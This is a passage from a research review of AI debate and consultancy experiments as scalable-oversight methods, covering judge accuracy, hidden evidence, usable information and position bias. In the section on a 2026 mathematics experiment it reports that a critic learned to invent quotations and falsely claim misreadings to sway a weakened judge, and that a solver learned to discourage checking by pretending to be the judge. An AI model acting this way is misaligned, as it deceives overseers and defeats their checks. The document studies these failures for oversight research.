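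These papers have titles saying that debate does not help, but their results need not contradict those of Khan and colleagues, because the baselines differ. In the two-turn experiment, judges had snippets for both sides even in the condition without arguments. They therefore already had most of what a debater could retrieve for them, and the comparison measured only what the arguments added. The one-turn experiment measured the effects of snippets and arguments separately, and the snippets appeared to help while the arguments did not. The quotation ablation, which used models instead of human writers and judges, had a similar result.

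In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge could not open the story. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations, so the two debaters could together reveal about 1.8% of an average story in each round. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy.

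The experiment had no condition in which judges answered without a debate, but each judge estimated how likely each option was before the debate began. In 91% of debates these estimates lay between 45% and 55%, so judges would probably have scored little more than 50% on their own. Unlimited debates could eventually reveal the whole story and remove the gap in knowledge between judge and debaters, so Michael and colleagues gave judges a small penalty for each extra round.

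| Experiment | Judge's view of the story | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds, plus snippets | Same material without arguments | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for up to 5 minutes, plus snippets | Same material without arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Short certified quotations | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
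| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Verified quotations | Direct answering | 60% | 88% |

The table is consistent with the view that debate helps by passing on text the judge lacks, but the experiments also differed in ways other than access to the story. The debaters in the later human experiment had competitive experience and could respond to the judge's questions, and consultancy is a weaker baseline than a judge with well-chosen snippets. The debaters' skill clearly mattered to some extent, because when Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy, even though the judge still could not see the story.

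In their data, who selects the text also matters more than how much is passed on. The debates quoted 61% as much material as the consultancies but led to more accurate verdicts. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. After debate, the most common failure, found in 46% of the wrong verdicts, was that the debater arguing for the correct answer had missed an important argument or passage.

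### Other hidden texts, and one set of questions used twice

In the 2024 comparison, Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit with other hidden texts and other models, for all but the weakest judge. But every judge did better when given the text itself than with debate. They conclude that even a weak judge uses information best when it gets that information directly. If a developer can give the judge the text, debate has no advantage on such questions. Debate is useful in practice for texts that a judge cannot read, perhaps because they are too long or too technical.

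Even when the judge can't see the evidence, adding a second debater can lower accuracy if the first usually tells the truth. With the hidden text available, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer 88% of the time. When the model could choose which answer to defend, judges were more accurate with one consultant than with a debate. Debates did better when the model had chosen wrongly, because judges were much less likely to follow it when an opponent objected.

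The judge also depended on the debaters more in some tasks than in others. BoolQ uses Wikipedia articles, and Kenton and colleagues note that a model may already know the facts in them, so hiding an article withholds less from the judge than hiding an obscure story does. They also found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on hidden-evidence tasks but had little effect on its accuracy on closed questions. They suggest this is because a judge without the text has to rely on the debaters' statements.

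The closest thing to a controlled comparison is GPQA, which was tested with and without an expert's explanation that only the debaters could read and quote. A judge working alone sees the same thing in both versions, so direct answering is identical. Any difference in how much debate helps should therefore come from the explanation or from chance.

These forms belong to two groups of tasks, and debate helped more of the judges in the group where evidence was hidden, as the retrieval account predicts. A result for GPQA alone would be stronger evidence, but Kenton and colleagues ran their significance tests on whole groups of tasks.

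The explanation also gives the debaters both knowledge they may have lacked and sentences to quote, which the tool can verify for the judge. The debaters' lack of knowledge was a problem when Khan and colleagues tried GPQA without any hidden text. An experimenter could separate the effects of knowledge and quotation by letting the debaters read the explanation but not quote from it. Debate would still help if the debaters' knowledge is enough on its own, but not if the judge needs verified quotes.

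## What arguments can add when nothing is hidden

Quoted passages account for much of debate's success when the text is hidden from the judge. If the judge already has every passage, information theory implies that arguments add nothing for an ideal judge. Real judges have limited computation and knowledge, so any gain from debate on a shared-input task has to come from helping with one of those limits.

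### Why a perfect reasoner learns nothing from the debate

Let X be everything that judge and debaters share, Y the correct option, and T the transcript of the debate. Mutual information, written I, measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually counted in bits, and a question with two options leaves at most one bit to learn. The argument has four steps:

1. The debaters produce T from the question, from what they know, and from the random choices a language model makes as it picks its words.
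2. Suppose they know nothing that the judge doesn't. Their knowledge is then part of X, so T depends only on X and on chance.
3. Chance has no connection with which option is right. Neither do the assigned sides, because each option gets a defender whatever the answer key says.
4. Once the judge has X, the transcript therefore carries no further information about the answer: I(Y; T | X) = 0.

The question and transcript together contain I(Y; X) + I(Y; T | X) of information about Y, which here equals I(Y; X) because the second term is zero. This is an example of the data processing inequality, the principle that processing data cannot increase the information it holds about something else.

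Step 2 fails when only the debaters can read a story, because the transcript then depends on a text outside X. The transcript can remove as much of the judge's uncertainty as reading the story would. Step 2 held almost exactly when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself on closed questions, because the judge and both debaters had the same knowledge stored in the same weights. But the judge's accuracy fell, which the argument cannot explain, because a perfect reasoner would have ignored a useless transcript and kept its answer.

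### Work the judge has not done

Suppose a judge must decide whether 8,051 is a prime number. The answer follows from the number alone, so a perfect reasoner would know it on reading the question, but most people wouldn't. If a debater writes that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the judge can do one multiplication and be certain that it isn't prime. The judge no longer has to guess, even though the debater revealed no hidden fact.

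An opponent becomes useful when the number is prime. The debater arguing that 8,053 is prime has nothing so simple to show, but it can challenge its opponent to name a factor. If a capable opponent fails to name one, the judge has good reason to believe there is none.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to measure this kind of help. They replace the ideal observer with one who can use only a limited family of prediction rules, called V. A rule that gave probability *p* to the outcome that occurred pays a penalty of −log *p*. The observer's uncertainty, H_V, is the lowest average penalty that the rules in V can achieve. Usable information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when the observer receives X:

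I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the result can differ widely from mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA. In the ordinary sense, the encrypted text contains as much information as the original, because anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the original from it. A reader who understands only plain language can use almost none of that information until somebody decrypts the text. Computation can therefore create usable information, even though the data processing inequality rules this out for ordinary information.

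In a debate, the judge keeps the question and receives the transcript in addition. *Conditional probing* (2021), a paper on measuring what a representation adds to a baseline, has the formula for this case. With the shared inputs as the baseline, the usable information in the transcript is

I_V(T → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, T)

Debate can help even when nothing is hidden from the judge. If a judge would otherwise guess whether 8,051 is prime, arguments can remove a full bit of uncertainty, even though the conditional mutual information I(Y; T | X) is zero. The PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues also concerns a judge who can see the whole question and lacks only the computing power to answer it.

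Whether debate helps depends on whether the debaters can break the missing work into steps the judge can check. On some shared-input tasks, they can. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, a critic could show that a program was wrong by giving an input on which it failed, or reject a puzzle solution by pointing to a grid it did not fit. A question about the date of a treaty has no such steps, and the same is probably true of most MMLU history questions and many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The pooled 2024 results mix such questions with arithmetic and logic.

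Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, is never negative. Their definition lets the observer ignore any input, a condition they call "optional ignorance", so an extra transcript can do no harm on average. Several judges in the experiments nevertheless became less accurate after reading debates. The definition assumes the observer uses the best rule in the family, but a prompted language model is one particular rule, and nobody selected it for its skill at reading debates. There might be a better judge of the same size that would gain from the same transcripts.

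Even the best rule can do badly on individual cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value for an individual case can be negative, so the model would have done better to ignore the input. If a judge's probability for the right option falls from 80% before the debate to 50% afterward, the judge has lost about 0.68 bits, since log₂(0.5 / 0.8) ≈ −0.68. Debate helps overall only if the gains on other questions exceed these losses.

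### Facts that only the debaters know

Even when the judge and debaters read the same prompt, the debaters may already know a fact that the judge doesn't and that would settle the question. Step 2 then fails, as it does when a story is hidden from the judge, and the transcript could inform even a judge who reasons perfectly.

Such facts are hard to pass on to the judge. A judge who sees a verified quotation knows that the words are in the story, but when a debater states from memory that Handtalk beat a professional in the 1990s, the judge knows only that the debater wrote it. The judge can rely on the statement only as far as they trust the debater. Both debaters have instructions to persuade, and one of them is defending a wrong answer. The opponent can also state the contrary just as firmly and loses nothing by doing so.

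One pair of claims in the debates of Carro and colleagues is about United States policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s. The true claim is that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it amounted to exploratory research. To stay consistent, the debater with the false claim has to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. A judge who remembers Concorde can dismiss this immediately, but hardly needed the debate. A judge who has never heard of Concorde reads two fluent histories of aviation and cannot look anything up to check them.

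Bayes' rule shows how much such a judge should change its mind. The judge should multiply its odds on an answer before the debate by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this transcript if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. If each debater would make equally confident and detailed claims in either case, the ratio is 1 and the judge should keep its original opinion.

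In practice the two sides rarely argue equally well. An invented history may contradict itself or conflict with something the judge knows, and the debater who invented it may struggle to answer a specific objection. These signs give the judge some evidence, though less than a document would.

It is hard to tell from the experiments how strong the arguments are. Kenton and colleagues measured higher Elo ratings for debaters defending right answers, which could mean that true arguments are recognisably better. But the judge in their main analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could already answer most of the questions by itself, so the debater on the right side would win most debates even if both sides argued equally well. Their results with Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge were somewhat similar, but the same objection applies to every question that model could answer by itself.

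Kenton and colleagues also read 12 TruthfulQA debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. They judged only one impossible to settle without verified outside information. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater on the wrong side had chosen a reading that suited its answer. They attributed two more to poor debating by the side with the right answer, two to an inattentive judge and one to a logical error. This is weak evidence that uncheckable facts are a minor problem, because the debaters were the same model as the judge and had few facts to offer that it lacked. The same count for a weaker judge would be more informative.

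Michael and colleagues found that human debaters helped judges who couldn't see the story, but they are cautious about applying that result to this kind of gap. They say a hidden text is a limited form of expertise and that it is unclear how debate would work with larger gaps in knowledge. They also say they have not shown that debate extracts everything the debaters know.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the judge treats a critic's speech as a claim to verify, not as "testimony to summarize". A judge of computer code can verify such a claim by tracing the program on the critic's example. On a question of pure recall, even a careful judge has nothing to check the claim against. Experimenters could give the judge a search engine, but they would then need to compare that judge with one who has the search engine but no debate.

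### How many mistakes a debate must correct

A transcript that corrects some of the judge's verdicts will usually overturn some right ones too. The rule for when the corrections outweigh the losses is plain arithmetic, not a finding from any of the experiments. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy alone, *c* the share of its wrong verdicts that the debate corrects, and *m* the share of its right verdicts that the debate overturns. Its accuracy after the debate is

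*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The change in accuracy is (1 − *a*)*c* − *am*. This is positive only if

*c* / *m* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

| Judge's accuracy alone | Ratio *c*/*m* needed to break even | Largest possible gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 25 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 15 |
| 95% | 19 | 5 |

If a judge is right 50% of the time without debate, debate improves accuracy when it corrects a larger share of the wrong verdicts than it overturns of the right ones. If the judge is already right 85% of the time, the share corrected has to be more than about 5.7 times the share overturned, because right verdicts outnumber wrong ones 85 to 15.

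The same quality of debate can therefore make one judge more accurate and another less accurate. Suppose a debate corrects 40% of wrong verdicts and overturns 15% of right ones. A judge that starts at 50% accuracy gains 20 points, loses 7.5, and ends at 62.5%. A judge that starts at 85% gains 6 points, loses 12.75, and ends at about 78%.

The QuALITY experiments hid the story from the judge, which keeps *a* near 50%, where the bar for debate to help is lowest. Sharing all the inputs raises both *a* and the bar on any question the judge can partly answer. This alone could turn a large benefit from debate into a small or negative one, even if the debaters argued just as well.

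The judges that Carro and colleagues tested without first giving them a belief show how hard the higher bar is to meet. GPT-5.2 needed a ratio of 5.6 to gain accuracy. It did gain, so it must have corrected at least 37% of its wrong verdicts, and more if it also gave up some right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate and gave up at least 7% of its right verdicts.

Carro and colleagues also ran the debates with a lower starting accuracy. They added a general belief about the topic to the judge's instructions, true in half of the trials and false in the rest. This lowered every judge's starting accuracy to about 50%, where the ratio needed is close to 1.

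| Judge | Before and after debate, no belief given | Before and after debate, belief given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit the rule. Neither gained when it started with high accuracy, and both gained significantly when they started low (p = 0.022 and p < 0.001). The other three did not change significantly when they started near 50%, and GPT-5.2 gained significantly only when it started high. Low starting accuracy makes a gain easier but doesn't produce one by itself, because the debate still has to correct more wrong answers than the number of right answers it turns wrong.

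Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also show that a strong judge makes few mistakes for debate to correct. When its instructions contained a false belief, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, a net correction of about 17% of its mistakes. Correcting the same share for a judge that starts at 92% would add at most 1.4 points. The comparison is rough, because a belief that the experimenters wrote into the prompt may be easier or harder to change than a genuine mistake.

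Debates that are less reliable than the judge can still help if the judge knows when it is guessing and follows them only then. Suppose a judge knows the answer to 70 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 30, which gives it 85 right answers on average. Suppose also that the debates point to the right answer 60% of the time, whether or not the judge knows it. If the judge follows the debate on every question, it averages 60 right answers. If it follows the debate only where it would have guessed, it gets an average of 18 of those 30 right instead of 15, which raises its total to 88.

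Questions that a judge would have to guess at are often hard for the debaters too, as Khan and colleagues found on GPQA. On closed questions, then, debate has little room to improve on the judge's own answer when the question is easy, and the debaters may have few good arguments when it is hard. Debate is most likely to help on questions that the debaters can answer and the judge cannot, provided that the debaters can also show why the answer is right.

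### What assigned sides throw away

A strong model's answer, without any argument, is often the most useful thing it could give a weak judge. On the closed questions, a judge could have scored 84% by deferring to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Assigning sides hides which answer the stronger model would choose, because in every transcript one debater defends the right answer and the other defends the wrong one. The fact that a debater defends an option is therefore no evidence that the option is right (a likelihood ratio of 1). If the stronger model, which is right 84% of the time, had chosen the option itself, the ratio would be 0.84 / 0.16, or 5.25 to 1 in the option's favour. A judge that is right 65% of the time and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones should then defer to the model whenever they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the odds are about 2.8 to 1 that the model is right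 in such a disagreement.

Experimenters discard this information on purpose. One of the researchers behind earlier consultancy and debate experiments explained why in a comment on *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), a post about the alternative. If people are fairly sure that a model is 90% accurate, they can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising it at all. Starting every method from even odds makes it easier to see what the supervision itself adds. That is a good reason for the design, but an assigned-side experiment therefore does not measure the most that a weak judge could get out of a strong model.

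Roger proposes training a consultant that chooses which answer to defend. The consultant justifies its answer, a non-expert rates how likely the answer is to be correct, and the rating becomes the consultant's reward. After training, the consultant's choice is the final answer, with no verdict from the judge. Roger argues that if true answers are easier to defend, even a dishonest consultant will learn to choose them, because they earn more reward.

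Under some assumptions, this works better than debate. Suppose justifications for right answers earn an average rating of 52 and justifications for wrong answers an average of 48, with a standard deviation of 20 for each. If a judge compares one of each, the right answer wins only about 56% of the time. A trained consultant that knows the averages and cannot predict the variation will choose the right answer every time. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows one of Roger's toy models, whose assumptions Roger calls somewhat unrealistic.

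Open consultancy depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones when nobody replies. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that a consultant could make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and a non-expert might accept it, whereas in a debate the non-expert would have to compare that case with a better one. If false answers earn higher ratings, the consultant will learn to choose them. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AI systems, but considered it an open empirical question when, and for which tasks, this starts to matter.

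Kenton and colleagues tested simpler versions without training the models, reusing the sessions with assigned sides. For open consultancy, they kept the sessions in which the consultant defended the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen. For open debate, they labelled the debater with that answer the protagonist. The judges could not know which speaker was defending its own choice, so these results show the effect of the arguments, not of the extra information an announced choice would give them.

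In open consultancy, the judges were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. On closed questions, the consultant was right 84% of the time. A judge that accepts the same share *t* of its right and wrong answers has an accuracy of 0.84*t* + 0.16(1 − *t*), or 0.16 + 0.68*t*, which is 77% when *t* is 90%. Such a judge cannot exceed the consultant's 84%, and the more answers it rejects, the lower its accuracy, because it rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate.

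The judges followed the protagonist less often in open debate than in open consultancy. They were somewhat less accurate when it was right, but much more likely to notice when it was wrong. The weaker judges still scored higher overall with open consultancy on closed questions, and the strongest judge did about equally well with both.

The break-even rule explains how a large improvement on the model's mistakes can fail to raise overall accuracy. A judge that defers to the model starts at 84%, so to break even, an opponent has to raise the judge's accuracy on the model's wrong answers by 5.25 times as much as it lowers it on the right ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the opponent raises the judge's accuracy from 5% to 50% where the model is wrong and lowers it from 95% to 85% where the model is right. The judge gains 7.2 points and loses 8.4, so its overall accuracy falls by 1.2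 points even though it catches far more of the model's mistakes.

These mistakes also seem hard to catch. Judges did worse when consultants defended a wrong answer that the model would have chosen itself than when consultants were assigned a wrong answer at random. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions the strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, the judge's own knowledge is least reliable on the questions where the strong model needs correcting.

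The better of the two formats depends on what the judge's verdict is for. Someone who only wants an answer, and knows that the model is right 84% of the time, should defer to it. For training, deferring is useless because it rewards the model for the answers it already gives, including the 16% that are wrong, so Kenton and colleagues consider it most important for a weak judge to notice when the stronger model is wrong. We also know the 84% figure only because these questions have an answer key. On questions that people cannot answer, nobody could tell how much to defer to a model, and a judge would defer as much to a model that had learned to choose whatever is easiest to defend as to an honest one.

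Fixed positions may also make the discussion less informative. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models identify their disagreements together, examine the evidence for each, and either reach agreement or identify the crux. Non-expert models judged with 62.1% accuracy after this procedure, against 49.2% after a standard debate. Under these rules, a model with a weak case can concede, which gives the judge information that an assigned debater is supposed to conceal. But the procedure also replaces the aim of persuading the judge with a shared search for the truth, so the result does not show how much of the difference came from dropping the fixed positions. Cooperating models that share a mistake may also agree on it, and then the judge hears no argument for the right answer.

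## How the judge's own reasoning limits debate

If one debater writes that 8,051 is 83 times 97 and the other denies it, a judge who can't multiply has no better reason to believe either of them than before, even though the decisive argument is in the transcript. This matters more on closed questions than on questions about a story hidden from the judge, where debaters can show verified passages instead.

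### Twenty-four wrong verdicts

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues read 24 complete debates, 12 on PrOntoQA and 12 on TruthfulQA, in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong option. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge had made a logical error. In the twelfth, the debater with the right answer had argued poorly. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge failed to act on it.

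The check a judge needs to make can be small. Suppose the premises are that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are not herbivorous, and that Fae is a cat. The wrong option includes the line "carnivores are herbivorous", and Bob points out that this contradicts the second premise. The judge can confirm this by comparing two short sentences. But if Alice replies that Bob has misread the premise, a judge that doesn't reread it can only weigh one debater's claim against the other's.

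The count of 11 out of 12 is not very informative, because PrOntoQA supplies every premise and a judge's errors there will almost always be errors of reasoning. The losing debater had often named the flaw, which is more informative, but Kenton and colleagues don't say how often. They also read only one judge's failures. The same judge may have acted on a named flaw in hundreds of debates that it decided correctly.

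Still, the judge and the debaters were all Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model found the flaw as a debater but missed it as a judge, so a lack of ability cannot be the whole explanation. The debaters could reason privately before each speech, while the judge had to answer immediately. A debater also has instructions to look for flaws in one particular case, whereas the judge has to work out which accusations from both sides are true.

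Ambiguous questions accounted for half of the failures on TruthfulQA. On the Go question, for instance, a debater defending 1996 could count games in which the professional gave the program a head start. A judge answering alone would probably have read the question in its usual sense, because no debater would have suggested another. More precise wording might help in such cases, but better logic would not help much.

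Michael and colleagues suggest that debate could fail in a more serious way, without anyone making an obvious mistake. On some questions, the best strategy for both debaters may lead to arguments too complex for the judge to understand, and the debate ends in a stalemate. Based on their human judges' errors, they conclude that better training for judges would help, and that a better interface or AI assistance might too.

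### A critic that knows the answer but cannot convince the judge

The transcripts suggest that a judge can miss a correct argument. A 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to measuring how hard it is to get such an argument across. They used an answer key to train two versions of a critic, while keeping the model that wrote the mathematics solutions fixed. They rewarded one version for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and the other when the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reached the correct verdict after reading its critique.

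The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including ones to problems it had not trained on, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have stuck too firmly to its first assessment, or that its verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from. They leave the cause to future work and warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable.

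The critic's task may also explain some of the difficulty, since writing a convincing explanation takes more skill than giving a verdict. The judge's task was also harder than spotting a mistake, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. A judge that accepts the critic's objection may therefore have to solve the problem itself before giving a verdict.

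It can be hard to persuade judges of the truth and easy to mislead them. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and these tactics easily swayed the judge. The judge could have caught the invented quotations by checking them against the solution.

Elasky and colleagues report that most errors on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles came from adopting the framing of the proposer (the model that wrote the solution), while errors on programming problems came mostly from taking shortcuts. A judge that has adopted the proposer's rule for a puzzle may check the solution carefully against that rule without testing whether the rule is right.

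The instructions to the judge also affected the results. Scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. For one pair of Qwen models on programming problems, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points under the main prompt but by only 7.3 under a simpler one. The gap shrank because the judge did better with a consultant under the simpler prompt, while its score with debate hardly changed. About half of debate's apparent advantage therefore depended on the wording of the judge's task. In another pair, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, did not gain from debate even with the simpler prompt, so a badly worded prompt is unlikely to explain its failure.

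### When the judge reasons in writing

Asking judges to reason step by step before answering did not help in the 2024 comparison, which surprised Kenton and colleagues. They suggest that a weaker judge that writes out its own reasoning disregards possibly better reasoning from the debaters. They also cite Stureborg and colleagues (2024), who observed that step-by-step reasoning made language models worse evaluators.

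This explanation is plausible for hidden-evidence tasks, because a judge that disregards the debaters loses its only access to the text. It is less plausible for closed questions, where a judge that ignores the debate relies on its own answer. For GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, that answer was nearly as accurate as their verdicts with debate.

Alternatively, the models of 2024 may not have been very good at reasoning in writing about a long exchange. A judge that makes an early mistake may base the rest of its verdict on it. If this is the cause, rather than neglect of the debaters, written reasoning should also lower accuracy when the judge answers directly, without a debate.

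The 2026 mathematics experiment suggests that a newer judge benefits from reasoning. Kenton and colleagues weakened Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. As the solver and critic trained against it, this judge became much worse than the reasoning judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The experiment changed both reasoning and answer length, and the judge assessed a single mathematical solution, so the result does not directly contradict the 2024 one. It is still a reason not to assume that current judges also do better without reasoning.

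The added round in which the solver replied to its critic helped this weakened judge, which then seemed to focus more on the mathematical details. In preliminary trials, the same reply did not help the normal judge. A judge that can work through a problem by itself apparently needs a long debate less, which may be one reason extra rounds did so little in 2024.

The other participants can also affect how much a judge checks. When the solver trained with no critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody was training the judge. The solver had learned to write in ways that discouraged checking, including pretending to be the judge and commenting on its own solution. With a critic present, the judge kept checking step by step. An experiment that gives a judge exam questions and fixed, untrained debaters would not show this benefit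 of debate.

### Position bias

Some verdicts depend on the order in which the judge reads the answers. Kenton and colleagues measured this by averaging the positions of the answers each judge chose. The right answers were evenly divided between first and second place, so a judge with no preference for either position would average 1.5. Judges often had a preference, and it was stronger in debate than with a consultant or in direct answering.

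Suppose a judge decides 80% of debates on their merits and always chooses the second option in the rest, where it is right half the time by luck. The average position of its choices is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.6. This looks like a minor bias, but it can mean that the arguments had no influence on one verdict in five.

Khan and colleagues recommended putting every question to the judge twice, with the answers and speeches in the opposite order the second time. In the 2024 comparison, this made no significant difference to average accuracy and only slightly reduced the variance, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that randomising the order is enough. Randomising is a reasonable way to measure accuracy without judging every question twice, but it doesn't make the judge any better at reading a debate, and the order bias remains in each individual verdict.

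It is not clear why the bias should be larger in debate. A judge that cannot tell which argument is better may choose by position, which would make the bias a symptom of poor reasoning. But the format could also cause it. Alice always defended the first option and spoke before Bob in each round, so a preference for the most recent speech would add to any preference for the second option. If confusion is the cause, the bias should be concentrated on questions the judge finds hard, whereas a preference for the latest speech should also appear on easier ones.

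### Why better debaters changed so little on closed questions

If judges decide by the quality of the arguments, better debaters should make them more accurate. The five debaters that Kenton and colleagues rated were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the best of four drafts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings. The Elo ratings assume that debater *i* beats debater *j* with probability

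1 / (1 + 10^((E_j − E_i)/500))

On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 61% of the time.

Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on hidden-evidence tasks but made little difference on closed questions, where the debaters' ratings were also closer together. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the judge depends more on the debaters when it cannot see the text.

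A judge that evaluates arguments well could still produce the same pattern if it already knew the answers. A judge that knew every answer and ignored the speeches would give all five debaters the same rating, because each defends the right answer half the time and would therefore win half its debates. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had little room to affect its decisions. The small effect on closed questions is therefore weak evidence that the judge used the arguments badly.

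The ratings also contain hints of poor judging. Gemma 7B, the weakest debater, did relatively better when Gemini 1.0 Pro was the judge, perhaps because a weaker judge is less able to tell a poor argument from a good one. Both Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues speculate that models prefer text from their own model family, which would mean the judges were rewarding a style of writing.

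*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a related result from debates on TruthfulQA, using a set-up modelled on the 2024 one. The debaters' success stayed constant as their general ability increased, while the judge's success rose with its own ability. The paper treats this as promising because a capable overseer may remain effective against very persuasive models. However, a more capable judge probably also knows more of the TruthfulQA answers before the debate begins. Its higher success would show that it uses the arguments better only if its lead over direct answering also grew.

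Carro and colleagues tried to remove this complication by telling judges with an assigned belief to ignore their general knowledge, but three of the five still made no significant gain.

### Training judges on debates

The judges tested in 2024 may simply have lacked practice at weighing debates. Kenton and colleagues suspected that, with some fine-tuning on debates, these judges would do better with a debate than by answering the question directly.

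The 2024 post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reported a test of this idea on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong answers, and two copies of GPT-4o then debated, one defending that answer and the other the right one. Each debate had three turns, in which the debaters wrote their opening statements independently and then replied to each other.

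The experimenters fine-tuned each judge on 500 complete debates with the correct answers. They also fine-tuned a "blind" version of the same judge on the same 500 questions and answers, without the debates. The experimenters then evaluated both versions on 1,000 test questions. They ran the judge with debates twice on each question, swapping the order of the debaters, and averaged the two results.

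| Fine-tuned judge | No debate | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best of four drafts | Debaters the same model as the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.20% | 73.15% | 75.20% | 69.75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.25% | 79.75% | 77.65% |
| GPT-4o | 79.80% | Not tested | Not tested | 82.85% (not significant) |

With the best drafts, the two weaker judges gained 6.0 and 6.75 points. If the two scores in each comparison were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about two points, so these gains are unlikely to be chance. GPT-3.5's gain of 3.95 points without draft selection is only about two standard errors, so it could more easily be chance. The experimenters give one score per condition, so it is unknown how much the results would vary if they repeated the fine-tuning.

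Without fine-tuning, the GPT-3.5 judge scored below the blind judge with every debater. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because only the blind judge had trained on the task, but the experimenters also say that prompting alone did not help on closed questions. Prompting also gave a negative result on GPQA, which has too few questions for fine-tuning.

### Weighing arguments or learning the task

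Both versions of each judge trained on the same questions, so the gain cannot come from learning more chemistry or law, or from getting used to two-option questions. But a judge can learn several things from 500 debates besides how to weigh an argument.

The judge may have learned to recognise when GPT-4o is arguing for an answer it would not choose itself. The experimenters note that training models to be helpful and harmless may limit their ability to argue for answers they "know" to be false. If those arguments tend to be vaguer or more hesitant, the judge can pick the right side from their tone without understanding the chemistry. It would then be relying on GPT-4o's own answer, which assigning the sides is supposed to hide.

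GPT-4o mini scored 79.25% and 79.75% with GPT-4o debaters, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o (a slightly later version of the model) scored 79.80% with no debate. Debate thus brought the weaker judge almost exactly to the stronger model's accuracy. The judge could have followed GPT-4o's good arguments or detected GPT-4o's beliefs. Rewriting all the speeches in the same tone before the judge reads them would help distinguish these explanations.

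The debates also gave the judge written reasoning, while the blind judge trained only on answers. GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points from debates between copies of itself, about three quarters of its gain from GPT-4o's debates without draft selection. Its copies knew nothing that it didn't, so much of its gain may have come from seeing a problem worked through. A blind judge could work through the problem itself if it had room to reason before answering. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from debates between copies of itself, possibly because its reasoning was too weak to help. The study has no blind judge that reasons in writing and no condition with a single consultant, so it cannot show that an opponent was necessary.

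One result suggests that the judges had not learned a general skill. When the experimenters trained a judge on debaters ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, debate brought no benefit. They presume that the judge learned to ignore the debates. This would make sense if many of the weaker debates contained nothing useful, but a judge able to recognise a good argument should have kept using the better ones.

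A commenter on the post raised a similar concern about the graph of debater strength. The judge had trained on debates by GPT-4o, so it might have been less accurate with weaker debaters only because their debates were unfamiliar. The reply was that training a separate judge on each debater's transcripts would give roughly the same graph. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* provides some support from hidden-evidence tasks. Its judge never trained on transcripts from the debaters it assessed, yet its accuracy rose as they became more skilled.

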